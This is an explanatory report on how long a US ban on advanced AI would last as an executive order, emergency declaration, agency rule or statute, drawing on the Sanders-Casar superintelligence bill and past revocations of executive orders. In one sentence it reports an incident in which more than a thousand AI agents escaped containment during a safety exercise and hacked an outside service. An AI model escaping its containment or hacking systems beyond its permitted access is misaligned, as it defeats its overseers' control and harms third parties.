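# How long a US ban on advanced AI would last: executive orders, emergency declarations, agency rules and statutes

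## The four legal forms a US ban on advanced AI could take

A ban on advanced AI would prohibit developing or deploying AI systems above some level of capability or computing power. The United States has no such ban as of December 2026, but members of Congress have proposed one, and a president could attempt something similar without Congress. A ban could take the form of an executive order, an emergency declaration, an agency rule or a statute. These differ in who makes them and how hard they are to undo, so the choice of form strongly affects how long a ban would last. A court could strike down any of the four as unlawful, and how long a lawful ban survives depends heavily on elections.

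### Orders, declarations, rules and statutes

The Constitution divides the federal government into three branches. Congress, made up of the House of Representatives (435 members) and the Senate (100 members), writes the laws. The president heads the executive branch, which carries out the laws, mostly through agencies such as the Commerce Department. The courts settle disputes over what the laws mean and whether officials have exceeded their powers.

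A statute is a law that Congress passes and the president signs, or that Congress passes over the president's veto. It can bind anyone in the country, make violations punishable by prison and create new agencies. Only Congress can repeal a statute, by passing another one.

An agency rule is a regulation that a federal agency issues under authority from a statute. Congress often writes a general command and leaves details, such as a computing threshold or the terms of a license, to the agency. The agency normally publishes a proposal, takes public comments and then publishes a final version with its reasons. Once in force, the rule binds companies much as a statute does. The agency can withdraw it through the same kind of procedure, and Congress can cancel it by passing a law.

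An executive order is a president's written directive to the executive branch, based on powers that the Constitution or a statute gives the president. It needs no vote or comment period, and it can take effect the day the president signs it. Because it is directed at government officials, it can restrain a private AI company only if a statute lets the president regulate what the company does. Any later president can revoke it with a signature.

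A national emergency declaration, made by the president under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, lets the president use emergency powers that Congress has granted in other statutes, but it prohibits nothing by itself. The most relevant of these statutes to AI is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), which lets a president restrict certain dealings with a foreign connection. In practice, a ban of this kind would be an executive order, perhaps with agency rules to add detail, and its legal authority would depend on the declaration. The president can end the declaration at any time, Congress can end it by a resolution that the president may veto, and it lapses after a year unless the president continues it.

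A statute overrides any conflicting executive order, emergency declaration or agency rule, and the Constitution overrides statutes. In the classic case, from 1952, the Supreme Court struck down President Truman's order seizing the country's steel mills because neither the Constitution nor any statute gave him that power. The ranking between orders and rules is less clear. A president can order an agency to start rewriting a rule, but the order does not repeal the rule, and the agency still has to follow its procedure. A new president can therefore cancel a predecessor's order on the first day in office, but undoing a predecessor's rule usually takes longer.

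### How a bill becomes law

A bill starts when a member of either chamber introduces it. The chamber numbers it and sends it to the committee that handles its subject. For example, Sen. Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* on March 25, 2026. The Senate read it twice (a formality) and referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. Most bills never get past this stage. A committee that takes an interest in a bill can hold hearings, amend the text and vote to send it to the full chamber.

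A bill needs a simple majority to pass either the House or the Senate, but senators must first end debate. Since 1975, the Senate's Rule XXII has required three-fifths of all sitting senators, or 60 when no seat is vacant, to cut off debate on a bill. Forty-one senators can therefore block almost any bill by refusing to end debate, a tactic known as the filibuster. The threshold is a Senate rule and not part of the Constitution, so a majority could remove it for bills, as Senate majorities did for nominations in 2013 and 2017.

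A resolution to end a national emergency or cancel a recent agency rule can pass the Senate without 60 votes. So can certain budget bills, under a procedure called reconciliation, but senators can strike provisions from these bills if their effect on the budget is merely incidental to their purpose. A ban on building AI systems would very likely count as such a provision, so it would probably need 60 votes.

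Both chambers of Congress must pass the same text. The president then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign the bill or veto it. If the president does neither, the bill becomes law unless Congress has adjourned in the meantime. Congress can override a veto with two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, which at full attendance means 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate. It has overridden fewer than one in ten of the vetoes returned to it.

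Repealing a statute takes the same steps as enacting one, so a statutory ban would be hard to pass and also hard to repeal. Opponents would need 60 senators and a president willing to sign the repeal, or two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto.

### The calendar from 2027 to 2029

Each Congress lasts two years. The current one, the 119th, ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then dies. Sponsors who want to try again have to reintroduce their bills and start over.

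Democrats won both houses in the November 2026 elections, so from January 2027 a Democratic Congress will face a Republican president, Donald Trump. His term ends on January 20, 2029, and the Constitution bars him from winning another, so a new president will take office that day. The November 2028 elections will also fill every House seat and about a third of the Senate, and the new Congress will convene on January 3, 2029.

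For the next two years, a statutory ban needs either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. His record so far makes his signature look unlikely. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that at the UN General Assembly in September 2026 he repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI and described the technology as a race with China that the United States is winning. An executive order, emergency declaration or agency rule could ban advanced AI without a vote in Congress, but only under a president who wanted the ban. The next realistic chance of that comes in 2029, when a new president takes office. Possible 2028 candidates are already positioning themselves on AI. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press story, notes that Gov. Wes Moore of Maryland had announced a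 plan to regulate AI and that Gov. Gavin Newsom of California had signed an order speeding up a state law on independent oversight of AI companies.

### What a ban would prohibit

The fullest proposal for an outright ban is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders wrote with Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. They announced it on September 3, 2026, and released the text on September 23. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to stop or pause development if the technology advanced beyond their safeguards, and the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* presented the bill as a way to hold them to those promises. The announcement also cited a July 2026 incident in which, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), more than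 a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

A criminal law needs a more precise definition of "superintelligence" than the ordinary one, AI that surpasses people in general. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary that accompanied Sanders and Casar's announcement, gave two definitions, and meeting either would be enough. The first covers a system that shows, or that someone could easily modify to show, capabilities that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. The second covers a system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government.

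The first definition had become narrower by the time the text appeared. It now covers a system that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). An AI that only matches people in many fields would have met the earlier definition but not the later one. The change is significant given how capable the leading models already are.

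The bill would ban the development and deployment of superintelligent systems, with no end date. The ban would also cover any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic," meaning a trait that could lead to superintelligence. According to Roll Call, these traits include the capacity to deceive humans, to modify its own functions, and to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

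Critics have focused on this part of the bill. In a hostile but closely argued opinion piece, Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Del Schlangen pointed out that any one of the six listed traits makes a system illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy, even inside the company that built it. One of the six is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. Schlangen cited an estimate from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of an earlier period (March 2024 to October 2025), and that most of the speedup came from the use of AI in research and development. Whether a doubling counts as "greatly" is debatable, but the bill's sponsors described today's models in their press release as able to "automate research to build smarter AI." By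 that description, the permanent ban would cover products already on the market. Casar has said, correctly, that the bill would not pause all AI systems, but this does not answer the objection, which concerns the most advanced ones. The bill's breadth also affects how long the ban would last, because a ban that outlaws existing products has rich and motivated opponents from its first day.

Besides the permanent ban, the bill would pause work on "advanced" AI, which the sponsors' section-by-section summary defines as systems trained with 10^25 or more operations (individual calculations). Public estimates put OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, above that line. The pause would begin immediately and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was ready to regulate. After that, Stan reports, any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Companies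 would have to file plans before starting development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public. The department would also monitor frontier systems (the most capable ones) for dangerous capabilities, supervise the removal of those capabilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence built despite the ban.

Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. According to Reason, the criminal penalties cover reckless as well as deliberate violations. Companies would face what the summary by Sanders and Casar calls the "corporate death penalty," which usually means forced dissolution. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence, using tools such as export controls.

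The bill combines statute and agency rules. The permanent prohibition, the pause and the penalties would be in the statute, which only Congress could change. The detailed standards for charters and approvals would be agency rules, which a later administration could rewrite without asking Congress, as long as it stayed within the limits of the statute.

### Where things stand in December 2026

The Senate version of the bill is S. 5493, and neither chamber has passed it. The Associated Press considered it unlikely to pass in the outgoing Republican Congress, which has struggled to agree on much milder AI rules. Some employees of leading AI companies endorsed it, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, shares the sponsors' worry and gave them credit, but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary."

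Sanders was still pressing for passage around the beginning of December. He called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech covered in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026). A senator's use of the phrase has no legal effect, because only the president can declare an emergency under the National Emergencies Act. His concern has some public support, however. Giella cites a Politico poll in which about two in three Americans saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity.

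S. 5493 will almost certainly die when the 119th Congress ends on January 3, and it would then have to be reintroduced. Casar seems to be preparing for a narrower bill. In November he called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI, and suggested that it might attract Republican votes. If Trump vetoes a bill, Congress will need some Republican votes to override him.

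Other proposals stop short of an outright ban. Rep. Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Homeland Security Department order emergency shutdowns, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026).

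None of these is law, and no federal statute bans or pauses the development of frontier AI. Existing federal constraints rest on executive action, chiefly two steps taken in June 2026. An executive order set up a voluntary framework for government access to new models before their release, and the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models. A statute authorizes the export controls but lets the executive branch decide when to apply them, so an administration can lift such a restriction without a vote in Congress.

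## What it means for a ban to last

A ban can stay legally in force long after it has stopped restraining anyone, so there are two ways to measure how long it lasts. Formal durability is how long the ban stays in force before it expires or is repealed, revoked or struck down. Operative durability is how long the ban keeps companies from building forbidden systems they would otherwise build.

An invented case shows how far the two can diverge. In March 2029 Congress makes it a crime to train AI systems above a certain size, and for four years the Justice Department enforces the law. In March 2033 a new president's attorney general announces that the department will bring no cases under it, and two companies start training the same month. Congress gets around to repealing the statute in March 2041. The ban had a formal durability of twelve years and an operative durability of four. (The executive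 branch did something similar in 2025, when it declined to enforce a statute against the video app TikTok.)

Technical progress can also weaken a ban without any official decision. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes a global halt, the number of operations needed to train an AI to a given level of capability has been falling about threefold each year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of 81 over a four-year presidential term, so a system that took 10^26 operations to train in 2029 would take roughly 10^24 in 2033. That would put it below the fixed limit of 10^25 for the pause in the Sanders-Casar bill. A limit on capability, like the one in the bill's permanent ban, would not weaken in this way, but regulators can measure a capability with confidence only once a system has it.

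Operative durability is sometimes the longer of the two. *After the sunset*, an article on temporary legislation, argues that laws can keep influencing behavior after they expire, including behavior that never depended on enforcement. If an AI ban led companies to break up research teams and cancel data centers, some of those effects would last after the ban ended.

### Defaults, veto players and delay

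How long a ban's text survives depends on three features of its legal form: what happens if nobody acts (the default), how many people or bodies must agree to end it, and how much time and effort ending it takes. Political scientists call a person or body that must agree to a change a "veto player".

| Legal form | If nobody acts | Who must agree to end it | Cost and delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | Continues | The president | A signature, with effect the same day |
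| Emergency declaration | Lapses after a year | The president | A signature, or letting the anniversary pass |
| Agency rule | Continues | The agency, which usually follows the president | A new rulemaking, often a year or more, and probably lawsuits |
| Statute | Continues, unless the text sets an end date | The House, 60 senators and the president | A full trip through Congress |

Congress can also end an order, a declaration or a rule, but the table gives the usual route.

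Gersen, a law professor, points out that temporary and permanent laws differ only in whether they lapse or continue when the legislature does nothing, but that this difference matters greatly in practice because passing any legislation is so difficult. The filibuster makes a permanent statutory ban harder to repeal, but it also makes a ban with an end date harder to keep, because supporters then need 60 senators to renew it.

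Policy is generally easier to change when fewer veto players must agree, as *Veto Players and Policy Trade Offs* notes, but their preferences matter as well as their number. If one party holds the House, the Senate and the presidency, and all three want repeal, they act almost as a single player, with only the Senate's 60-vote rule in their way. Delay can prolong a ban even where one person effectively decides. A president who wants to repeal an agency rule will usually succeed, but the work takes months of staff time, and there may be dozens of other rules to undo first.

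How long a policy lasts depends only partly on its legal form. Levinson and Sachs (2015), in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, distinguish formal entrenchment, through devices such as the rules for repealing laws, from functional alternatives that protect a policy by other means. The political scientist Eric Patashnik described some of these to the Niskanen Center, saying that policies tend to last when they build coalitions with a stake in them, weaken their opponents, and lead companies to make hard-to-reverse investments in the expectation that the policy will continue. An AI ban would probably meet these conditions poorly, because its benefits would be spread thinly over everyone while its costs would fall on a few very rich companies.

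### A rough model of survival

A one-line model gives a feel for how dangerous elections are to a ban. Let p be the chance that an election changes the president's party, and r the chance that the new president then ends the ban. If every election is an independent draw, the chance that the ban survives n elections is

(1 − pr)^n

The White House changed parties in 11 of the 19 presidential elections from 1952 to 2024, so p is about 0.58. For a ban that the president can end alone and that the other party dislikes, we assume that r is 0.8. Each election then has a 46% chance of ending the ban, so the ban has a 54% chance of surviving one election, a 29% chance of surviving two and a 15% chance of surviving three. If r is 0.5 instead, the chance of surviving three is 36%. Both values of r are guesses, and the record of presidents revoking their predecessors' orders is a better guide.

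Now suppose that another ban is much harder to undo and has only a 5% chance of ending at each election. It would have an 86% chance of surviving three elections and even odds of lasting about 54 years. *How long do policy changes matter?* estimated a similar half-life, about 50 years, for policies that voters had passed by referendum. But it found that the risk of repeal was much lower after the first few decades, so a constant 5% is a simplification. It also found that policies likely to attract more interest after passage were somewhat less persistent, and an AI ban would surely attract a lot of interest.

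Elections are not really independent. Since 1952, parties that had held the White House for a single term have lost it in 3 of 10 elections, while those that had held it longer have lost it in 8 of 9. If a Democrat takes office in 2029 and bans advanced AI by executive order, these small samples suggest the ban would have a 76% chance of surviving the 2032 election, rather than the 54% that assumes independent elections, and a much lower chance of surviving the 2036 election.

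The chances of revocation at successive elections are also correlated. Suppose 0.8 is the chance that the opposing party is hostile to the ban, and that the party's attitude never changes. A ban that survives one handover to that party will then survive the others, and the chance that a ban lasts through three elections rises from 15% to 26%.

Foreign competition could instead raise r above its starting value. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if US companies halted. Without an agreement that also binds China, a president who inherits a four-year-old American ban might face a Chinese lead. The model also leaves out courts, Congress and presidents who change their minds about their own bans.

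### Why a short lapse could matter

Most laws can lapse briefly without serious harm. If a tax lapses for six months, the Treasury loses six months of revenue, and Congress can restore the tax. The argument that a superintelligence ban needs to be more durable rests on three premises: superintelligence's development is hard to reverse, a gap of months may be long enough to develop it, and companies can wait out a ban they expect to end.

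A later Congress could ban superintelligence again, but it could not erase the knowledge of how to build it. Developers can easily copy a trained model, and published methods remain available. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that a halt has to come before anyone trains a dangerous system, because afterwards governments would have to control the use of AI as well as its training, which would be far more intrusive.

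Some proposals would make part of this reversible. Under Plan A, a US-China deal that the AI Futures Project has sketched, each country could destroy computing capacity that the other had built since the deal began. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes two methods: kill switches that the rival controls, and data centers in third countries, where the rival could destroy them without bloodshed. In *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Forethought doubts that governments would go through with it, because the economic cost would be enormous and immediate, and adds that a cheating country could copy out its models and research first. The premise therefore seems right about knowledge and model files, but only partly right about chips.

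Whether a few months would be enough depends on how fast AI improves once it does most of the AI research. The AI Futures Project uses an illustrative figure of 18 months to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) builds an economic model around that figure. In the model, progress accelerates so sharply that the second half of the capability scale takes about three months, and the model is calibrated so that three quarters of the catastrophe risk falls in that half. If something like this is right, and companies are already close to AI that beats top experts when a ban lapses on Inauguration Day, they could build it before Congress finishes its hearings.

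But the 18 months is an input to the model, and Gan presents the numbers as a scenario. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* finds empirical support for rapid progress toward fully automated AI research, but says the effect of that automation on the pace of capabilities is less well understood. A three-month lapse would also matter much less if companies were still years from the dangerous level.

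A ban does not keep labs at that distance if they go on buying chips. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models the effect of a delay, assuming that computing power doubles every six months. A lab that starts a year late can follow its original research schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. If it still uses half, its research goes faster than originally scheduled. Extending the same equations to a four-year ban during which labs keep buying chips shortens the 18-month climb to less than two months. Forethought finds the same effect in Plan A, using the AI Futures Project's own estimates. If the deal collapsed in 2033, the extra computing power would make the final stage of development 25 times faster. If it collapsed in 2040, that stage would be about 600 times faster.

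Companies could still earn money from the chips by running existing models for customers. They could also prepare training data for later, which the AI Futures Project lists among the biggest pitfalls of a pause. A company that gives a ban a 54% chance of surviving the next election has good reason to do both. These are hard-to-reverse investments of the kind Patashnik described, except that companies would make them on the assumption that the policy will end.

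Making a ban last is a problem of credible commitment, because a promise that others do not believe can fail before anyone breaks it. *Parchment and Politics* (Levinson 2011) discusses the old comparison between a constitution and Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast, and asks what could bind a political community as the ropes bound him. Companies would have to believe that the government was bound to an AI ban from the first day, when they decide how many chips to order.

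### Objections to making a ban hard to undo

If chips and research matter this much, a ban's legal end date may matter less than it seems. *An International Agreement* says that a country with existing AI chips could break out of a deal quickly, but that rebuilding could take a decade or more if governments had decommissioned the chips and their supply chain. By that logic, a five-year ban that removed the hardware could delay superintelligence longer than a ten-year ban that let hardware accumulate. This is a good reason not to judge a ban only by how long it legally lasts. But an order to scrap the hardware would be harder to pass, and it would give the industry even more reason to fight the ban while it lasted.

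A short ban might also be enough if it gave lawmakers time to write a better law. The AI Futures Project treats a full pause as a stopgap until the government can set rules under which training resumes, and it expects US-only limits to gain "at most a year or so." Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) finds that in many of its models the best pause begins once general AI is ready to deploy, because researchers learn fastest when they can study the actual system. That pause often lasts months or a few years. The models count only the interests of people already alive, and giving weight to future generations could justify waiting longer.

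The extra time helps only if someone uses it well. Kysar (2011) argues that expiry dates tend not to give lawmakers the better information that supporters of temporary laws promise. No one has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides, which Gan identifies as the central unknown in proposals to slow AI down. Bostrom warns that after a premature pause, people might conclude that it was pointless and be less willing to pause again when it would help.

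He also worries about the opposite failure, in which a brief moratorium becomes permanent. About 170,000 people die every day, and he argues that superintelligence could eventually prevent many such deaths. *Veto Players and Policy Trade Offs* notes that many scholars see a conflict between the capacity to sustain good policies and the capacity to change bad ones. A ban that is hard for a hostile president to undo is also hard to lift if new evidence shows it is no longer needed.

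One answer is to tie the end of the ban to a condition. The October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, quoted in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), called for a prohibition "until there is broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable, along with strong public support. A statute could adopt that test, but someone would have to decide when scientists had reached consensus. If an official whom the president could fire made that decision, a new president could end the ban without Congress. If Congress made it under its ordinary rules, 41 senators could keep the ban in force long after scientists had agreed that development would be safe and controllable.

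## Executive orders and their revocation by a successor

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders*, a valid executive order has the force of law and stays in effect after the president who issued it leaves office, until a court strikes it down or someone modifies or revokes it. Congress can cancel an order that rests on powers it gave the president, as it did with George H. W. Bush's order to create a fetal tissue bank, or it can refuse to fund the order. But a president who supports the order can veto the cancellation, and the Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that Congress has modified fewer than 4% of executive orders. The main threat to an order is therefore the next president, who can revoke it without Congress.

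### How revocation works

A president revokes an executive order by signing a new one that names the old one and declares it revoked. This requires no vote, advance notice or stated reason. The Administrative Procedure Act, which sets the procedure for agency rules, does not apply, because the Supreme Court held in 1992 that the president is not an "agency" under that law. The new order has to appear in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, but it can take effect before then, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024). An incoming president's aides can draft the revocation months before the inauguration.

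Presidents sometimes revoke their own orders too. In 2015 Barack Obama revoked his 2009 order on energy use in federal buildings and replaced it with a broader one. A president who banned advanced AI and then came to fear a Chinese lead could revoke the ban just as easily.

When a successor revokes an executive order, only the directive itself ends. By then officials may have issued rules, signed contracts, published guidance or opened new offices. Someone has to withdraw the rules, cancel the contracts, rewrite the guidance or close the offices, and each step has its own procedure. Issuing an order may also not achieve its aim. Obama ordered the closure of the Guantánamo Bay detention facility in his first week in office, and it was still open when he left.

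### The life and death of Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development and use of AI, on October 30, 2023. It was the centerpiece of his AI policy, though it banned nothing. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal it, and Donald Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, within hours of taking office. The order had lasted a little under 15 months.

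Trump's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) revoked Biden's AI order as part of a list of 78 actions, 67 of them executive orders and 11 memoranda. The AI order is 59th, between an order on COVID-19 vaccination rules for federal workers and one on sanctions over violence in the West Bank. In the opening paragraph, Trump criticizes diversity programs, border policy and "climate extremism" but does not mention AI. Biden had signed 162 executive orders by the Pew Research Center's count, so Trump revoked about 41% of them on his first day.

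A separate section of Trump's order directed two White House officials to review all actions agencies had taken under the revoked orders and to rescind, replace or amend them "as appropriate." Three days later Trump signed a second order that set up a review specifically for AI. In *Trump’s Week One Actions on AI, What’s Affected, and What Comes Next?*, Robusto reviewed the main products of Biden's order as they stood that week and concluded that the immediate impact of the repeal was limited. The fates of those products have since varied a good deal.

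The reporting duty was the closest thing in the order to a restriction on private companies, which could train any model as long as they told the government. Biden told the Commerce Department to make developers report plans to train models with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the limit for the pause in the Sanders-Casar bill. Developers also had to report safety test results and any very large computing clusters. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lapses unless Congress renews it.

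In September 2024, more than ten months after Biden signed the order, the department proposed a rule to turn this duty into a regular reporting system. It took comments but never published a final rule, so Trump's administration had none to withdraw when he revoked the order. The revocation removed the instruction behind the duty, and a general freeze on new regulations, also issued on his first day, stopped the proposal. A second proposal, from January 2024, would have made cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models on American hardware. It stalled in the same way, although the national emergency over cyberattacks that Biden had also relied on "remains in effect," as Trump told Congress in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025).

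*President Trump Revokes Biden Administration’s AI EO* (2025), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, describes two memoranda that the White House budget office had issued to federal agencies. One, from March 2024, covered managing the risks of the government's own AI, and the other, from October 2024, covered buying it. Both stayed in effect for only about ten weeks after Trump revoked Biden's order. Trump gave the budget director 60 days to revise them, and in April 2025 the office replaced both. The new versions dropped Biden's categories of "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI in favor of a single "high-impact" category. They kept many of the earlier requirements, including chief AI officers at agencies and extra checks on risky uses.

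The AI Safety Institute fared best after the revocation. The Commerce Department had set it up within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) under powers it already had, and the revocation left those powers intact. Many people assumed that Biden's order had created the institute, because the department announced it a day after he signed the order. More than 45 companies, universities and other groups, including Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had also backed a campaign for Congress to give it a permanent legal basis. Robusto expected the new administration to change at least its name, to something that stressed innovation and American leadership. In June 2025 the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It continued to test advanced models, with more attention to national security and to Chinese systems.

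Much of the rest was finished before Trump took office. The Biden administration reported at the end of 2024 that agencies had met the order's goals, apart from a few deadlines that fell in 2025. NIST had already published its guide to managing the risks of generative AI, which remained useful after the order was revoked. A ban on AI training would have much less lasting effect, because it would stop companies from training only while it was in force.

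Trump left some of Biden's AI orders in place that day. One, from August 2023, restricted American investment in Chinese AI, and Congress later wrote a revised version into law. Two others, from January 2025, covered building data centers and cybersecurity. Trump amended the cybersecurity order that June and revoked the data center order in July.

### Orders that survive a change of party

Biden, by contrast, had kept Trump's AI orders and built his own partly on Trump's earlier work. Trump signed an order to promote American leadership in AI in 2019 and another on "trustworthy" AI in the federal government in 2020. Together they directed NIST to lead work on technical standards and the budget office to look for ways to reduce barriers to using AI. But neither order stopped companies from doing anything, and Democrats had little reason to object to either.

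The ban on assassination is a better comparison, because it is a flat prohibition. Gerald Ford issued it in February 1976, after a Senate investigation exposed CIA plots to kill Fidel Castro and other foreign leaders. Jimmy Carter replaced Ford's order in 1978, and Ronald Reagan replaced Carter's in 1981, but both presidents kept the ban in their new rules for the intelligence agencies. Reagan's version is still in force. The ban has now lasted more than 50 years, through eight changes of party in the White House.

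The assassination ban has lasted partly because presidents have had little reason to revoke it. It binds only government employees and people acting for the government, so no industry loses money from it, and no candidate gains votes by promising to lift it. Government lawyers have also read it narrowly, taking the view that killing an enemy in war or in self-defense is not assassination. Obama could therefore order the raid that killed Osama bin Laden in 2011, and Trump the strike that killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in 2020, without revoking or changing the ban. An AI ban could also stay in place if it were read narrowly. For example, a president's lawyers could decide that a huge training run was really five smaller ones that the ban didn't cover.

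Since 1984, every change of party in the White House has brought a reversal of the Mexico City policy. Reagan introduced it that year to deny American family planning money to foreign organizations that perform or promote abortion. Bill Clinton ended it in 1993, George W. Bush restored it in 2001, Obama ended it in 2009, Trump restored and expanded it in 2017, Biden ended it in 2021, and Trump restored it again in 2025. All six reversals came within nine days of the inauguration. Presidents have mostly made them by memorandum rather than executive order, but memoranda have the same legal authority, as James Pfiffner and Joshua Lee of George Mason University explain in Good Authority's *Trump pledged to reverse Obama's executive orders* (2017).

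Even after several reversals, a new president may leave a policy in place. In 1992 George H. W. Bush ordered federal contractors to post notices telling workers they did not have to join a union. Clinton revoked the order in 1993, George W. Bush brought the notices back in 2001, and Obama revoked that order in 2009 and required a different notice. Trump left Obama's order in place throughout his first term.

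An AI ban would probably be less durable at first than the assassination ban but more durable than the Mexico City policy. Public worry about AI and support for AI investment both cross party lines. The ban's survival would depend largely on whether opposing it became part of what one party stands for, as happened with abortion funding. A presidential candidate could bring that about in a single campaign.

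### What the statistics show

The best-known reversals of executive orders exaggerate the risk that a successor will revoke one. Pfiffner and Lee found that presidents from Truman through Obama signed 4,244 orders, of which their successors reversed only 508, or 12%. Only 5% of those reversals came in a new president's first 30 days. A change of party made little difference, with an average of 7.8 reversals a year after a change and 7.1 without one. The likely reason, they suggest, is that most orders are routine and administrative, whereas the few that set policy "keep changing."

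In *To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (2017), the political scientist Sharece Thrower tried to explain why some executive orders outlast others. She applied survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, to orders from 1937 to 2013. The method follows each order from year to year and estimates how much a given feature raises or lowers the risk of revocation among orders not yet revoked. One of her ideas was that a president who faces a hostile Congress writes more moderate orders, which later presidents have less reason to revoke.

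Knowt's unsigned study notes on the paper, *Thrower 2017 AJPS- To Revoke or Not Revoke*, give the main numbers, which deserve some caution. Presidents had revoked 25% of the orders studied. The risk of revocation was 20% lower for orders issued under divided government, 30% lower for orders that rested on a recent statute, and 24% lower for orders on foreign policy. It was higher when the sitting president and the president who issued the order came from different parties.

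These effects would moderately improve an AI ban's chances of lasting. A ban with a 54% chance of surviving one election would have about a 61% chance (0.54^0.8) if its risk of revocation were 20% lower at every moment. If it also rested on a recent statute, and the two effects multiplied, the chance would be about 71% (0.54^0.56).

Even those gains may be overstated. Lowande and Poznansky, in *Executive Action that Lasts*, rebuilt Thrower's data and found errors, including 65 revocations attributed to the wrong president. They also found that about 23% of all the revocations came from a single 1986 order, in which Reagan revoked more than 360 old orders that his White House described as "obsolete or inactive." With the corrected data, they could make most of the effects positive, negative or insignificant by changing which other variables they included. The effect that held up best was disagreement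 between the president who issued an order and the one who inherited it. This would make an AI ban harder to protect from revocation, because the president who issues it can choose its statutory basis but can't control a successor's views.

Lowande and Poznansky had a different explanation for why orders last. They sorted about 6,500 orders by whether the results would be hard to reverse, as when the government sells land, declassifies secrets or moves troops. Presidents had revoked 21% of the hard-to-reverse orders and 30% of the others. An order had about an 11% chance of being revoked in the next full presidential term, and a successor from the other party raised that by about 4.5 percentage points.

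By this logic, a ban on training is fragile because it has to be enforced every day. An order that led companies to scrap their chips would be much harder for a successor to reverse, because the chips would be gone. However, the sorting was fairly crude. The researchers coded many orders by their titles alone, and Lowande and Poznansky counted any order with "prohibiting certain transactions" in its title as hard to reverse, though a president could lift many such prohibitions quite easily.

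A later paper, *Between Two Fires*, reports that presidents revoked 31% of the orders issued between 1949 and 2013, amended 21% and superseded 9%. These categories overlap, and half of the orders were altered in total. The revocation figure is far above Pfiffner and Lee's 12% partly because Pfiffner and Lee counted only reversals by successors. They credited no president except George W. Bush with more than 52 reversals, so their total cannot include most of Reagan's 1986 purge.

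The same manuscript finds that presidents are less likely to change existing orders when they face opposition from Congress or public disapproval. An unpopular president facing a hostile Congress might therefore hesitate before lifting a popular AI ban. But recent presidents have shown little sign of hesitation. In their first years in office, George W. Bush revoked 25 of Clinton's orders, Obama nine of Bush's, and Trump eleven of Obama's, and Trump later revoked 67 of Biden's in one day.

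If a new president comes from the other party and that party is hostile to an AI ban, 80% looks like a reasonable guess for the chance of revocation. The average executive order faces a risk of well under 20% in the next term, but it is routine, whereas an AI ban would be prominent, expensive for a powerful industry and easy to reverse. A better starting point for current politics is the 41% of Biden's orders that Trump revoked on his first day, which excludes those he revoked later. The two policies that presidents fought over most openly, on foreign aid for abortion providers and union notices, were reversed nine times in ten changes of party. If the risk under a new president from the other party were only 41%, the ban would have a 76% chance of surviving one election and a 44% chance of surviving three, given how often the White House has changed parties since 1952.

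### The June 2026 order

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security," on June 2, 2026, just over 16 months after he revoked Biden's AI order. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some of the new order's tasks resemble those in the revoked one. An administration can evidently return to ideas from an order it has revoked.

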